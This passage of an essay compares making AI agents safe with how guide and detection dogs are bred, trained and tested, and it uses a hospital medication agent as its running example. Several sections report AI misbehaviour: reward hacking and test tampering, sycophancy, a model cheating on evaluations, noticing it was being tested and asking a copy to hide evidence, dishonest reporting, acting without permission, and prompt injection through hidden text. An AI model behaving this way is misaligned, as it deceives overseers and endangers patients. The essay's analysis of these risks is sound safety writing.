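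Some faults will get through, so engineers also limit the damage a fault can do, as with the blade guards on lawnmowers. A guard keeps a hazard away from people, and an interlock makes a dangerous action impossible until some condition holds. On many infusion pumps, opening the door squeezes the tube shut so the drug can't run freely into the patient. The clamp works even if the software has crashed. Many pumps also store a list of drugs with maximum doses, so a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0 gets a warning, and above a hard limit the pump won't start.

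Parts of an infusion pump wear out, so technicians measure its flow at set intervals and replace what has worn. If a pump injures someone anyway, the hospital reports it, and the manufacturer looks for the same defect in other pumps of that model. Pumps of the same model share a design, so one injury can lead to a recall that fixes thousands of them. Worn parts, faulty software and typing mistakes still hurt patients, but people usually find out why and can do something about it.

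All of these methods depend on a specification, and nobody could write one for leading a blind woman through a crowded railway station. People have used dogs for that job and have had to make them safe in other ways.

### The case for the animal comparison

Müller calls living with animals the original value alignment problem, meaning the problem of making an agent behave in line with human values. In her view, people solved it long ago through domestication, by shaping what animals do. Breeders chose calmer dogs and owners trained them not to bite the postman. This was enough, even though the dogs never understood why biting is wrong. In the Middle Ages, people sometimes treated animals as moral agents and put pigs and horses on trial for killing someone. Those trials now look absurd, and they presumably did little to make other animals safer.

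Müller proposes that people do the same with AI agents by training them to be morally competent while keeping the authority to make the rules and the responsibility for what happens. She calls this stance paternalistic because an AI agent would have no more say in the rules than a dog has.

The rules would differ from case to case. Müller wants more caution as a system becomes more autonomous and its users more dependent on it. A robot that looks after people with dementia therefore needs stricter rules than one that factory workers firmly control. The setting also affects which values come first, such as fairness in hiring or the avoidance of harm in war. We don't let people keep animals that they can't make safe, and Müller expects that some AI agents will prove unacceptable for the same reason.

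In *The New Breed*, Darling (2022) argues more broadly for comparing robots with animals. Darling, who studies how people interact with robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the usual comparison with humans does a lot of damage. It leads people to assume that robots must replace workers and friends, and it raises strange questions about who is to blame when a robot hurts someone. Like robots, animals sense, decide, act and learn, and people have long used them to do what they couldn't do alone. Oxen pulled ploughs, pigeons carried messages and dolphins found underwater mines. When Kozlov asked her about the farmer and the ox in *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, Darling contrasted that partnership with the approach of companies that simply try to replace people with automation.

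Darling accepts that robots differ from animals in some ways. She writes that a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender does, and that animals cope with the unexpected better than any machine. Her argument is mainly about what people should choose to build, so it could succeed even if oxen were rather dangerous. Müller needs the stronger claim that the methods people used on animals made the animals safe. Guide dogs and detection dogs are a good test of this claim because their trainers keep records.

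### Breeding for temperament

Müller takes her definition of domestication from a 2012 paper by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder. Zeder described it as a relationship that lasts over many generations and benefits both sides, in which people take significant control of how a plant or animal reproduces and lives "in order to secure a more predictable supply of a resource of interest". The resource may be wool, meat or, for a guide dog, presumably guidance.

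Scholars still disagree about how to define domestication. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, object to definitions that centre on human control and usefulness. They treat domestication as evolution, which happens to populations, not to individual animals. If they are right, Müller gives people a little too much credit for solving the problem, since some of the change may have been unplanned. It would also mean that nobody can domesticate an individual dog. Breeding affects what puppies tend to be like, but trainers still have to work with each puppy's temperament.

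The best-known attempt to reproduce domestication began in Siberia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the first generation consisted of 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. The team bred only the foxes that were friendly towards a human experimenter, for instance by whining and wagging their tails. About 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation were selected. The team occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to keep inbreeding low.

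Most of the original foxes reacted to people with fear or aggression. Several generations later their descendants sought people out, as *Human Social Evolution* describes, and the hormonal system that controls their response to stress had become less active. The foxes also changed in ways that nobody selected for. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that white spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within six generations, and that traits otherwise seen in dogs were widespread after the forty-second. Researchers later got similar results by breeding wild-caught rats for tameness.

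The foxes became friendlier within six generations, but they had a head start because their ancestors had already lived in captivity for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of those ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had foxes that could breed in captivity. The paper also calls the evidence for a general "domestication syndrome", a set of bodily changes that comes with tameness, problematic. That dispute doesn't matter much for safety, because nobody denies that the foxes became friendlier. It matters more that selecting for one kind of behaviour may have brought other changes. Floppy ears are harmless, but the breeders didn't choose them and couldn't have known that the side effects would be so mild.

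Breeding produced foxes that people could safely handle, but someone would still have had to train them for a job such as guiding a blind person.

### Selecting and training a guide dog

Guide Dogs, a British charity, breeds about 1,300 puppies a year and has the sort of control over reproduction that Zeder describes. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* followed 1,401 puppies born over about 13 months, nearly all bred by the charity. They had only 64 fathers between them. Most of the puppies were Labradors, golden retrievers or crosses of the two.

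*Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* describes how the puppies are then raised and trained. Between six and eight weeks of age, they get used to people and everyday life at a breeding centre. Each one then lives with a volunteer until it is 12 to 14 months old. At about 14 months it moves into kennels and learns the basics of guiding. At 18 months it starts on more advanced skills, which in most programmes include refusing a command that would take its owner into danger. At about 20 months the dog and its future owner begin training together. The dogs in the group of 1,401 entered formal training at 14.4 months on average, and those that qualified did so at 22.0 months.

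Many dogs trained for assistance work never qualify. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* cites a success rate of 30 to 50 per cent at five American organisations that train guide and service dogs, and of 43 per cent over 13 years at another. The second figure excludes dogs that failed for medical reasons or were kept for breeding. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* estimates that 50 to 70 per cent of assistance dogs leave training without qualifying, mostly because of their behaviour. The failure rate can reach 80 per cent for shelter dogs.

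A high failure rate is not necessarily a bad sign. A blind person would worry more about a programme that passed every dog than about one that failed half. *Rejections* found that organisations without a breeding programme, which take dogs from the general population, rejected only 40 per cent of them, though they might be expected to reject more. It suggests this is because organisations with plenty of their own puppies can be stricter.

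Much of the safety of guide dogs comes from rejecting the unsuitable ones. *Temporal consistency of behavior trait measurements in guide dogs* shows that at each successive assessment in a training programme, a larger share of the remaining dogs eventually succeeded, because staff kept removing those that did worst. But it isn't obvious which checks are worth doing. *Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* describes an international comparison in which organisations that tested puppies had more dogs still working a year after training, but formal temperament tests on adult dogs showed no such link.

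Müller writes that dogs can learn to respect human rules, which is true of the dogs that qualify for work. Trainers cannot teach this to every puppy, even after generations of breeding and a year or more of close attention, but they can tell fairly reliably which dogs have learned enough.

Some dogs that qualify still turn out to be unsuitable. According to *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*, about 70 per cent of the dogs that qualify with the charity Guide Dogs reach a healthy retirement, typically after about eight years of work. The charity withdraws about 14 per cent early because of their health and 16 per cent because of their behaviour. When a dog's behaviour makes it unsuitable, its owner depends on someone noticing in time.

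### Pairing a dog with a person

Any trained nurse can use the pump, but a dog that works well with one person may not work with another. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, researchers gave nine detection dogs a second handler. The dogs found fewer targets and spent more of their time distracted, and three did not work for the new handler at all. A police handler quoted in *Insights from the field* said that his gun will fire the same way for anyone who picks it up, but "The dog's not the same way."

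This makes it harder to say what a certificate covers. A hospital can learn a lot about every pump of a given model by testing one, whoever uses it, but a test of a dog applies to that dog with that handler, and the examiner still has to work out whether the dog or the handler is doing the detecting.

### Testing detection dogs

A blind person learns from daily use whether her guide dog is reliable. A police officer often can't judge a drug dog this way, because its job is to detect what he can't smell, so he needs some other reason to trust it.

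Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested how much handlers' expectations matter. They recruited 18 dog-handler teams, all certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. The searches took place in a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained either, according to the researchers' university (UC Davis, 2011). The researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms red paper would mark where a scent was hidden. None of the rooms actually contained a target scent. One room had nothing added, one had only the red paper, one had hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs, and one had the paper and the decoys in the same place.

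Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms, but where there was red paper, the alerts clustered around it. Handlers reported more alerts at the paper, which meant something only to them, than at the sausage that interested the dogs.

The experiment does not show how this happened. A handler may point, nod or stare without meaning to, and dogs are very good at reading people. Or the dog may pause near the paper, and a handler who expects an alert may mistake the pause for one. Lit, who used to handle detection dogs, wanted someone to repeat the study with video cameras to find out.

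In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) tested detection dogs without misleading their handlers about where scents were hidden, which is closer to ordinary patrol work. They had 20 professional and 39 amateur teams search three areas, the last of which was empty. They told about half of the handlers that there were two hidden scents in total and that one area had none. This made no difference to the number of false alerts. But the handlers who were told were just as likely to say they expected a scent in the last area, so the information may not have changed what they believed. There were also only ten professional teams in each group. Even though nobody misled the handlers, 40 per cent of the professional teams gave a false alert in the empty area.

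American courts have had to decide how much proof they need that a drug-detection dog is reliable. In the case behind *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a sheriff's officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate, and his German shepherd, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs that Aldo could detect. At a later stop Aldo alerted at the same door, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Florida's Supreme Court held that the first alert had not justified a search, because Wheetley had kept no full record of how often Aldo alerted when there were no drugs.

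The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records can make a dog look more or less reliable than it is. If a dog walks past a car full of drugs, nobody searches the car, so the mistake goes unnoticed. If it alerts to an empty car, it may have correctly smelled drugs that were there an hour earlier. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are. A court can therefore presume that an alert justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after such a test, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that assessed it. The defendant can dispute this, for example by arguing that the officer cued the dog. Aldo's certificate had expired, but the Court found his training sufficient: a 120-hour course, a 40-hour refresher with Wheetley and four hours of exercises every week.

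Kagan is right about field records, and her point applies to anything whose mistakes go unnoticed. But a controlled test still has the problem that Lit and colleagues found if the handler knows the answers. Wheetley hid the drugs himself in the weekly exercises, and according to the logs, Aldo found them every time. Harris's lawyers questioned whether the training had included enough blind tests, but they raised this too late for the court to consider. The court also required only a fair probability that a search would find something, which may be enough to justify searching a truck but would be a poor standard for declaring an airport safe.

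*Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results from a stricter test. It assessed 56 working teams from police forces, government and private companies, whose handlers were not told where the explosives were. To pass the American standard used in the study, a team must find at least 90 per cent of the explosives and give false alerts less than 10 per cent of the time. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day passed. The best found 88 per cent, with a false alert rate of 6 per cent, and 46 teams found less than 70 per cent.

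Some of the mistakes suggest what went wrong in training. The dogs gave false alerts most often to marker pens, and often to anti-static bags. Trainers use the pens to label practice explosives and the bags to store them, so some dogs had probably learned to respond to those smells as well as to explosives. In one trial the explosives were in parcels taped shut, which many handlers said they did not normally train with. Only 5 per cent of the teams found a particular explosive on the first day, but 67 per cent of a smaller group found it on the second. Teams that did well on the standard test also tended to do well in more realistic searches, which supports Kagan's view that controlled tests are informative, though the tests have to be hard enough.

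Even a good test covers only what the examiners thought to include. *Case Study: An Evaluation of Detection Dog Generalization* describes a suspicious bag left in an open field. Two certified explosives dogs sniffed it and did not alert, although it held 13 kilograms of explosive, far more than their agency was allowed to train with. The researchers suspected that the amount, the unusual mixture or the open field had made the bag too different from anything in the dogs' training.

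### What it cost

People got used to dogs over thousands of years, and many were bitten in that time. Modern methods of making dogs safe are quicker but still expensive. *Early Evaluation of Fearfulness in Future Guide Dogs for Blind People* puts the cost of one fully trained guide dog in France at about €25,000, and an organisation also has to pay for the dogs that fail.

These practices also harmed the animals. Moving a dog into professional training and then to a new home can be stressful for it, and dogs bred for protection work often have so much energy and drive that they make difficult pets. Belyaev's team produced friendly foxes by excluding 19 out of 20 males from breeding in every generation. Darling's history of working animals describes people setting pigs on fire to frighten off war elephants. She told Kozlov that we have treated most animals as tools and products and only some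 as companions.

Müller can reply that AI agents have no welfare, so people may discard as many failed versions as they like. If they do have none, that is an advantage over breeding dogs. But it doesn't help the people a failed version hurts before anyone discovers that it has failed.

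## What carries over from animals to the training of AI systems

Müller wants people to shape the behaviour of AI agents as they shaped that of dogs, and companies that build language models already do something similar. The company behind the medication agent first trained a model to predict text, then tuned it on people's preferences, then rewarded it for completing tasks, and then tested it. Each step has a rough counterpart in the life of a guide dog, but some of the differences make the agent harder to keep safe.

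### From predicting text to drafting orders

A new language model is a very large set of random numbers used to compute, from any piece of text, a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. Software runs the model on an enormous amount of writing and adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next. If the model gave that word a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is 1 per cent. Reducing this penalty over trillions of words teaches the model a good deal of grammar, pharmacology and psychology, because they all help predict the next word.

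Training a model to predict text resembles breeding an animal, because both produce dispositions before anyone starts training for a particular job. But Belyaev's team bred only from the friendliest foxes, whereas text prediction rewards only accuracy. A model's score improves as much when it predicts a swindler's emails as when it predicts a nurse's notes. Developers therefore start with a very capable model that nobody has selected for friendliness, and they have to make it friendly afterwards.

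Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, argues that dogs bring a nature of their own to training, which trainers can change but never erase, whereas people create all of a machine's nature. Balogh grants that some machines learn from experience but replies that they do so within conditions that programmers set. But programmers can set the conditions without choosing the result. Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, and some also developed floppy ears, which he had not selected for. Similarly, a language model can learn to imitate a swindler without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Later training then works on what the model learned from predicting text, much as a trainer works on a puppy's temperament.

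Preference tuning comes next. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Developers then adjust the language model until it writes answers that score well. This takes many judgements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite roughly 300,000 pairs for one published training recipe, Tülu 3, and over 1.4 million comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Some developers also write principles and have a model judge which of two answers fits them better, so that people don't have to compare every pair.

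Training a model with rewards resembles dog training, in which the trainer rewards closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour. But a trained model is more dependable than a trained dog in one respect. A dog may gradually stop sitting if it no longer gets biscuits for it. A model's reward is a number that software uses to alter the model, not something the model receives, so once the developer stops altering it, it needs no further rewards to carry on as before.

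Training by reward is less dependable when the people giving the rewards can't see what they are rewarding. A dog trainer can see whether the dog sat, but someone rating a summary of drug interactions sees only the summary and may well prefer one that sounds confident and agrees with what she already thought. Tuning on such ratings encourages flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, and the company later blamed this partly on a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the medication agent has the same fault, it will agree with a tired doctor who has misremembered a dose instead of correcting her.

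Reinforcement learning on tasks turns the model into an agent. The developer gives it a job in a simulated setting, such as repairing a program, and lets it try many times. A scorer, often an automatic one, marks each attempt, and software makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Trainers of detection dogs similarly hide a target and reward the dog for finding it. Reward hacking in models resembles what happened with the dogs that learned to alert to marker pens. Chen and colleagues describe it as exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. The dogs could only pick up on smells the trainers had left behind, but a model that can write software may rewrite the test used to check its program.

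Finally, developers test the model, and if it does badly they can retrain it or hold it back, as guide-dog organisations do with unsuitable dogs. Testing a model is more like testing an infusion pump in that the result applies to every copy. But it also resembles testing a dog with its handler, because the agent on the ward consists of the model and the hospital's instructions, software and records, and a change to any of them may change what the agent does.

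### Breadth, speed and language

A guide dog has one job, and its trainers can take it through most of what the job involves, from kerbs to escalators. The model inside the medication agent might also write computer code, summarise court judgments and comfort people whose marriages are ending, and nobody can rehearse all of that. Breadth also makes it harder to correct one fault without disturbing something else. When Chen and colleagues trained a model against ten faults at once, they had to reject any method that made one of the faults significantly worse.

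The faster a system acts, the more harm a fault can do before anyone notices. When a blind woman's guide dog drifts towards the road, she feels it through the harness and can stop after a single step. If an agent drafts an order every two seconds and a pharmacist notices a fault ten minutes after it appears, 300 orders may already contain it. Speed is a large part of why the hospital wanted the agent, so slowing it down that much would remove much of its value.

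The most useful difference is language. A hospital that changes its rule on sedatives can tell the agent in a sentence, whereas a trainer needs weeks to teach a dog to stop at a new kind of crossing. The agent can also ask what the doctor meant. But it has no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow. One of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied is prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction that someone has hidden in the material it is processing. For example, a line in a scanned letter might make the agent ignore the allergy list, whereas a stranger could not redirect a guide dog with hidden text. Language also allows the agent to give a false account of what it did, which a dog cannot do.

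### A thousand dogs and a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 guide dogs are at work, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. The number of dogs that make one averages 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. It will be between 4 and 16 on about 96 per cent of days, and above 20 on fewer than one day in 500. An organisation that can deal with 20 incidents a day will very rarely be overwhelmed.

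Now suppose that 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same medication agent. The copies share one flaw, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that something triggers it in all of them, such as a drug database update that gives two medicines nearly identical names. The average is again 10 failures a day (0.01 × 1,000), but the standard deviation is about 100, because all 1,000 copies fail on an average of one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. A hospital that tried the agent for 60 days would have about a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of seeing no failures.

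Real cases lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two systems' failures, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 that they always fail together, then the variance of the total for n systems that each fail with probability p is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 32, ten times that of the independent dogs. Dogs' failures are also somewhat correlated, since many dogs share a father or a training method, but no two dogs are as alike as two copies of a model.

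Because the copies receive different records and requests, many flaws will show up in scattered cases, more like the mistakes of dogs. The dangerous flaws are those whose trigger reaches every copy at once. Libert and colleagues found that changing only the wording of a request could reverse what a model did. If a software supplier put such wording into a template that every hospital used, it would affect all the hospitals at the same time. Someone who discovered a trigger could also send it to all the hospitals on purpose.

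Shared flaws also undermine independent checks, a standard way of catching errors. If a doctor and a pharmacist each miss 1 in 100 dangerous orders, and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same order only once in 10,000. A second copy of the medication agent may overlook exactly what the first overlooked, so adding it might not catch any more errors. But a developer that finds the flaw can correct every copy within hours, as a manufacturer can recall every pump of a model, whereas a trainer who discovers that dogs are alerting to marker pens has to retrain them one at a time.

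### Whether good behaviour lasts

Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt two things that anyone who relies on a trained agent assumes: that it will behave on the ward as it did in testing, and that its successor will be at least as good.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden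 source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code designed to reveal the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. When it counted them as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it counted them as successes, the figure rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the figure was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the model's training may not fully explain the cheating.

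Cheating on a coding test hurts nobody, but the way the model cheated is a problem for testing, because METR saw it reason about the environment in which it was being evaluated. A guide dog may behave better when the examiner is around, but it can't work out from the layout of a street that it is being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Justice Kagan's case for controlled tests of drug dogs would be much weaker if the dogs could tell that they were being tested.

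METR nevertheless found the episode fairly reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about it, which suggests that the monitoring would also catch something worse. The reported incidents include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since that training might teach a model to hide its intentions. On this view, a later model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, because it might have become better at avoiding detection. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it means that a hospital could not settle whether an agent is safe from its record alone, even a spotless one. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the post before publication. METR says that the review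 changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Guide-dog owners face the problem of successors only every eight years or so. Developers replace their models far more often, and a hospital's good experience with one model may not apply to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model completed difficult tasks with less help than earlier ones but was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

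Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* reports that the new model had improved on what she called "model laziness". On the ward, a lazy agent would skip the last check for drug interactions because a database was slow to respond, while an overeager one would use a colleague's login to finish it. Breeders of protection dogs face a similar trade-off over drive, but they have some idea where it comes from. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still had to investigate why the model had got worse.

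The decision can also be read as a success for the animal model, because OpenAI did what a good guide-dog programme does with an unsuitable dog. But an AI model can do harm outside the company before it is found unsuitable, which a puppy in training usually doesn't. Mint notes that many of the publicly known incidents of 2026 involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test.

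### Correcting faults quickly

The evidence is more encouraging on how quickly developers can correct faults once they have identified them. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI agents could correct such faults themselves. They set teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, one fault at a time. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a way of training a small model, trained it for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. It then kept making new attempts for up to two days.

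Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved. For each test this is

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

so a model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap. They combined the results for the tests of each fault with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. Closing 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 4 per cent on another gives an ordinary average of 34 per cent but a geometric mean of only 16. An agent could not do well by training the model for a single test.

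For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements mostly persisted in longer simulated conversations and when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains did not generalise when an agent had only one test to improve on, and roughly the same thing happened to the dogs whose training always involved marker pens. The agents' best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults those researchers addressed, though each of them had only one attempt.

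The corrections were far from complete. In two side experiments on flattery, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. In a more realistic trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, it brought the model to a score of 65 per cent in a simulated audit of all ten faults. The version that Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72 per cent. Guide-dog schools could not change a dog's temperament that much in so little time.

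Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters a great deal for agents because developers keep training models to complete longer and harder jobs, and GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and less honest at the same time. The method also needs a test for each fault, so it cannot address faults that nobody has thought of. A hospital whose agent had passed all ten audits would still know little about faults the audits did not cover.

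The automated trainers also needed monitoring. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and in a few others it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods they report came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 served as the trainer, the reviewer that approved the agents' code and the reviewer that confirmed cases of cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three. Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

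### Johnson and Verdicchio's objections

Some philosophers think the comparison with animals misleads people even where training works. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made the best-known case against the comparison in their 2018 article "Why robots should not be treated like animals". The legal philosopher John Danaher set out their arguments and answered them in "Are robots like animals?", a 2019 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

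Johnson and Verdicchio's main objection concerns moral status. They argue that people have duties to animals because animals can suffer, and that robots do not suffer and never will, except metaphorically. Danaher thinks they assert this more than they argue for it. Nobody can observe another creature's experience directly, so he thinks behaviour is the best evidence of it, in dogs as much as in machines. If a robot consistently behaved like a sentient animal, we would have no good reason to call the animal's suffering real and the robot's metaphorical. He doesn't claim that existing robots meet this standard. Müller can stay out of this dispute for now, because she agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio that AI systems have no moral status and uses animals to make a point about behaviour.

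Johnson and Verdicchio's second complaint does bear on her proposal. They say that a horse's owner trains a creature that nature supplied, whereas people build the whole of a robot, understand its circuits completely and write its instructions. They agree that someone should pay for the harm a robot does, but their reason is that it is an unpredictable product, not that it is like a horse. Danaher replies that domestic animals are partly artificial too, after many generations of breeding, and that nobody fully understands a complicated robot, which large teams assemble from parts that other people designed. The second point has become much stronger since language models arrived. No programmer wrote the numbers inside the medication agent, and its makers may be unable to say why it did something. Johnson and Verdicchio are still right in one respect, because a dog's breeder has little influence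 over it after the sale, while the developer of a model can keep changing it every month. More of the responsibility may therefore belong with the maker than the comparison with a dog and its owner suggests.

They also reject Darling's argument that cruelty to robots might make people crueller to one another, as some think cruelty to animals does. They doubt the evidence about animals, since farmers and slaughterhouse workers aren't generally cruel to other people. And if robots did have this effect, designers could make them look less human or stop them from showing signs of pain, an option we don't have with animals. Danaher largely agrees that the animal comparison adds little here, and that only evidence about robots could settle the matter. But he doubts the redesign would be easy, because people see personality in almost anything that acts. A nurse who gets used to giving curt orders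 to the medication agent may or may not start treating the porters the same way, and a hospital could find out by asking the porters, without any evidence about animals.

Parviainen and Turja (2021), in *Toward Abiozoomorphism in Social Robotics?*, worry about how comparing robots to animals affects animals. They want to narrow the gap between people and other animals while keeping a sharp line between animals and machines. In their view, calling a robot a companion species is a harsh reminder of how badly we treat living creatures, whose social standing has improved more slowly than that of some robots. They add that it encourages people to expect feelings and intentions that the machine doesn't have. This is a fair warning to companies that sell robots as pets, but it is not a reason to avoid borrowing a training method.

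The analogy with animals can be useful without being perfect, and its defenders usually admit its limits. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that doctors and soldiers who work with opaque AI systems think of themselves as handlers. He starts from the comparison with dogs and removes whatever doesn't fit. Much of what doesn't fit is what makes people feel safe around dogs, namely that each dog is an individual, can't read, and does only a few things at walking pace.

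### If AI systems could suffer

Müller's proposal is less demanding because she assumes that AI agents have no welfare. She concludes that people may give AI agents all the burdens of working together and keep all the benefits, which they may not do with a dog. She saw no sign that GPT-3 had interests of its own. Current models are far more capable, but Véliz's moral zombies were meant to show that a system can be capable without having welfare.

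Danaher's test is hard to apply to language models. A model trained on human writing will produce convincing descriptions of pain because people have written so many of them, whereas a dog does not learn to whimper from descriptions of pain. Developers can also train a model to deny that it feels anything, or to say that it isn't sure. Danaher raises a similar problem about animals, asking how we could know whether one suffered if genetic engineers had made it show no outward sign of suffering. Language models already present this problem, because what a model says about its feelings depends partly on what its developer wanted it to say. How the system works inside may be better evidence, but there is no agreement on what to look for.

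Even if Müller is wrong and the medication agent can suffer, that wouldn't make it morally responsible for anything, since a dog can suffer and still isn't accountable to the patients. Training could still make the agent safe, but its capacity to suffer would affect how people may train it. How much control we demand over a creature depends partly on whether we think it has interests of its own. Danaher gives the example of the neuroscientist José Delgado, who put electrodes into a bull's brain and used a radio control to stop it from charging at him. Owners could presumably control dangerous dogs in the same way, and Danaher thinks the main reason nobody requires them to is that it would be cruel.

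Developers currently have nearly total control over their models. They rewrite a model's dispositions, put it through thousands of unpleasant scenarios to see how it reacts, read its reasoning, stop it halfway through a task and delete the versions that fail. These are a developer's main advantages over a dog trainer, and each would need to be justified if the model had welfare. Some would be easy to justify because patients' lives are at stake, just as many things people do to animals are easy to justify. Others, such as running a distressing test ten thousand times when a hundred would be enough, might not be.

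If one medication agent could suffer, 1,000 copies might be 1,000 sufferers, and a flaw that made the work unpleasant would affect them all. Müller accepts that people may owe a working dog medical care and a retirement when it can no longer work. It is hard to say what retirement would mean for a model that its developer replaces after six months, or whether switching off one copy harms it if 999 others are still running. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the hospitals would still have to switch off all 1,000 copies, but they would have to recognize that the copies, as well as the patients, might have something to lose.

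## Limiting which tasks an AI system is given

A hospital can limit what the medication agent does without approval, even if it can't predict everything the agent will do. The agent could draft orders for a doctor to sign, place its own orders within doses set by the pharmacy, or order whatever it judges best. The same model would misjudge a patient's kidney function about equally often in each role. But an error in a draft harms nobody unless a doctor signs it, whereas an agent that orders freely could have the wrong drug on its way to the ward within seconds.

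### Drafting, ordering within limits and ordering freely

Müller's rules for AI agents vary with the type of agent, its relation to the people it affects, and the context in which it works. The hospital can use all three to decide how much freedom to give the medication agent.

She mainly uses "type" to mean how autonomous the agent is. An animal's species largely determines its autonomy, but a hospital can make the same model more or less autonomous by changing its permissions. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars to AI agents in general. At level 1, an agent only supports what a person does, like a grammar checker that suggests corrections or an agent that drafts orders. At level 2, it acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks. At level 3, it also decides when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound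 by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At level 4, it always works alone but people can override it. An agent that could order freely would be roughly at this level. At level 5, there is no human oversight.

An agent that orders within set doses is at level 2 if the pharmacy's software sends every unusual case to a doctor, and at level 3 if the agent itself decides which cases are unusual. At level 3, the patient's safety depends on whether the agent detects gaps in its own knowledge. Johnson and colleagues consider this one of the weaker abilities of AI systems, so the hospital would do better to leave the decision to the pharmacy's software.

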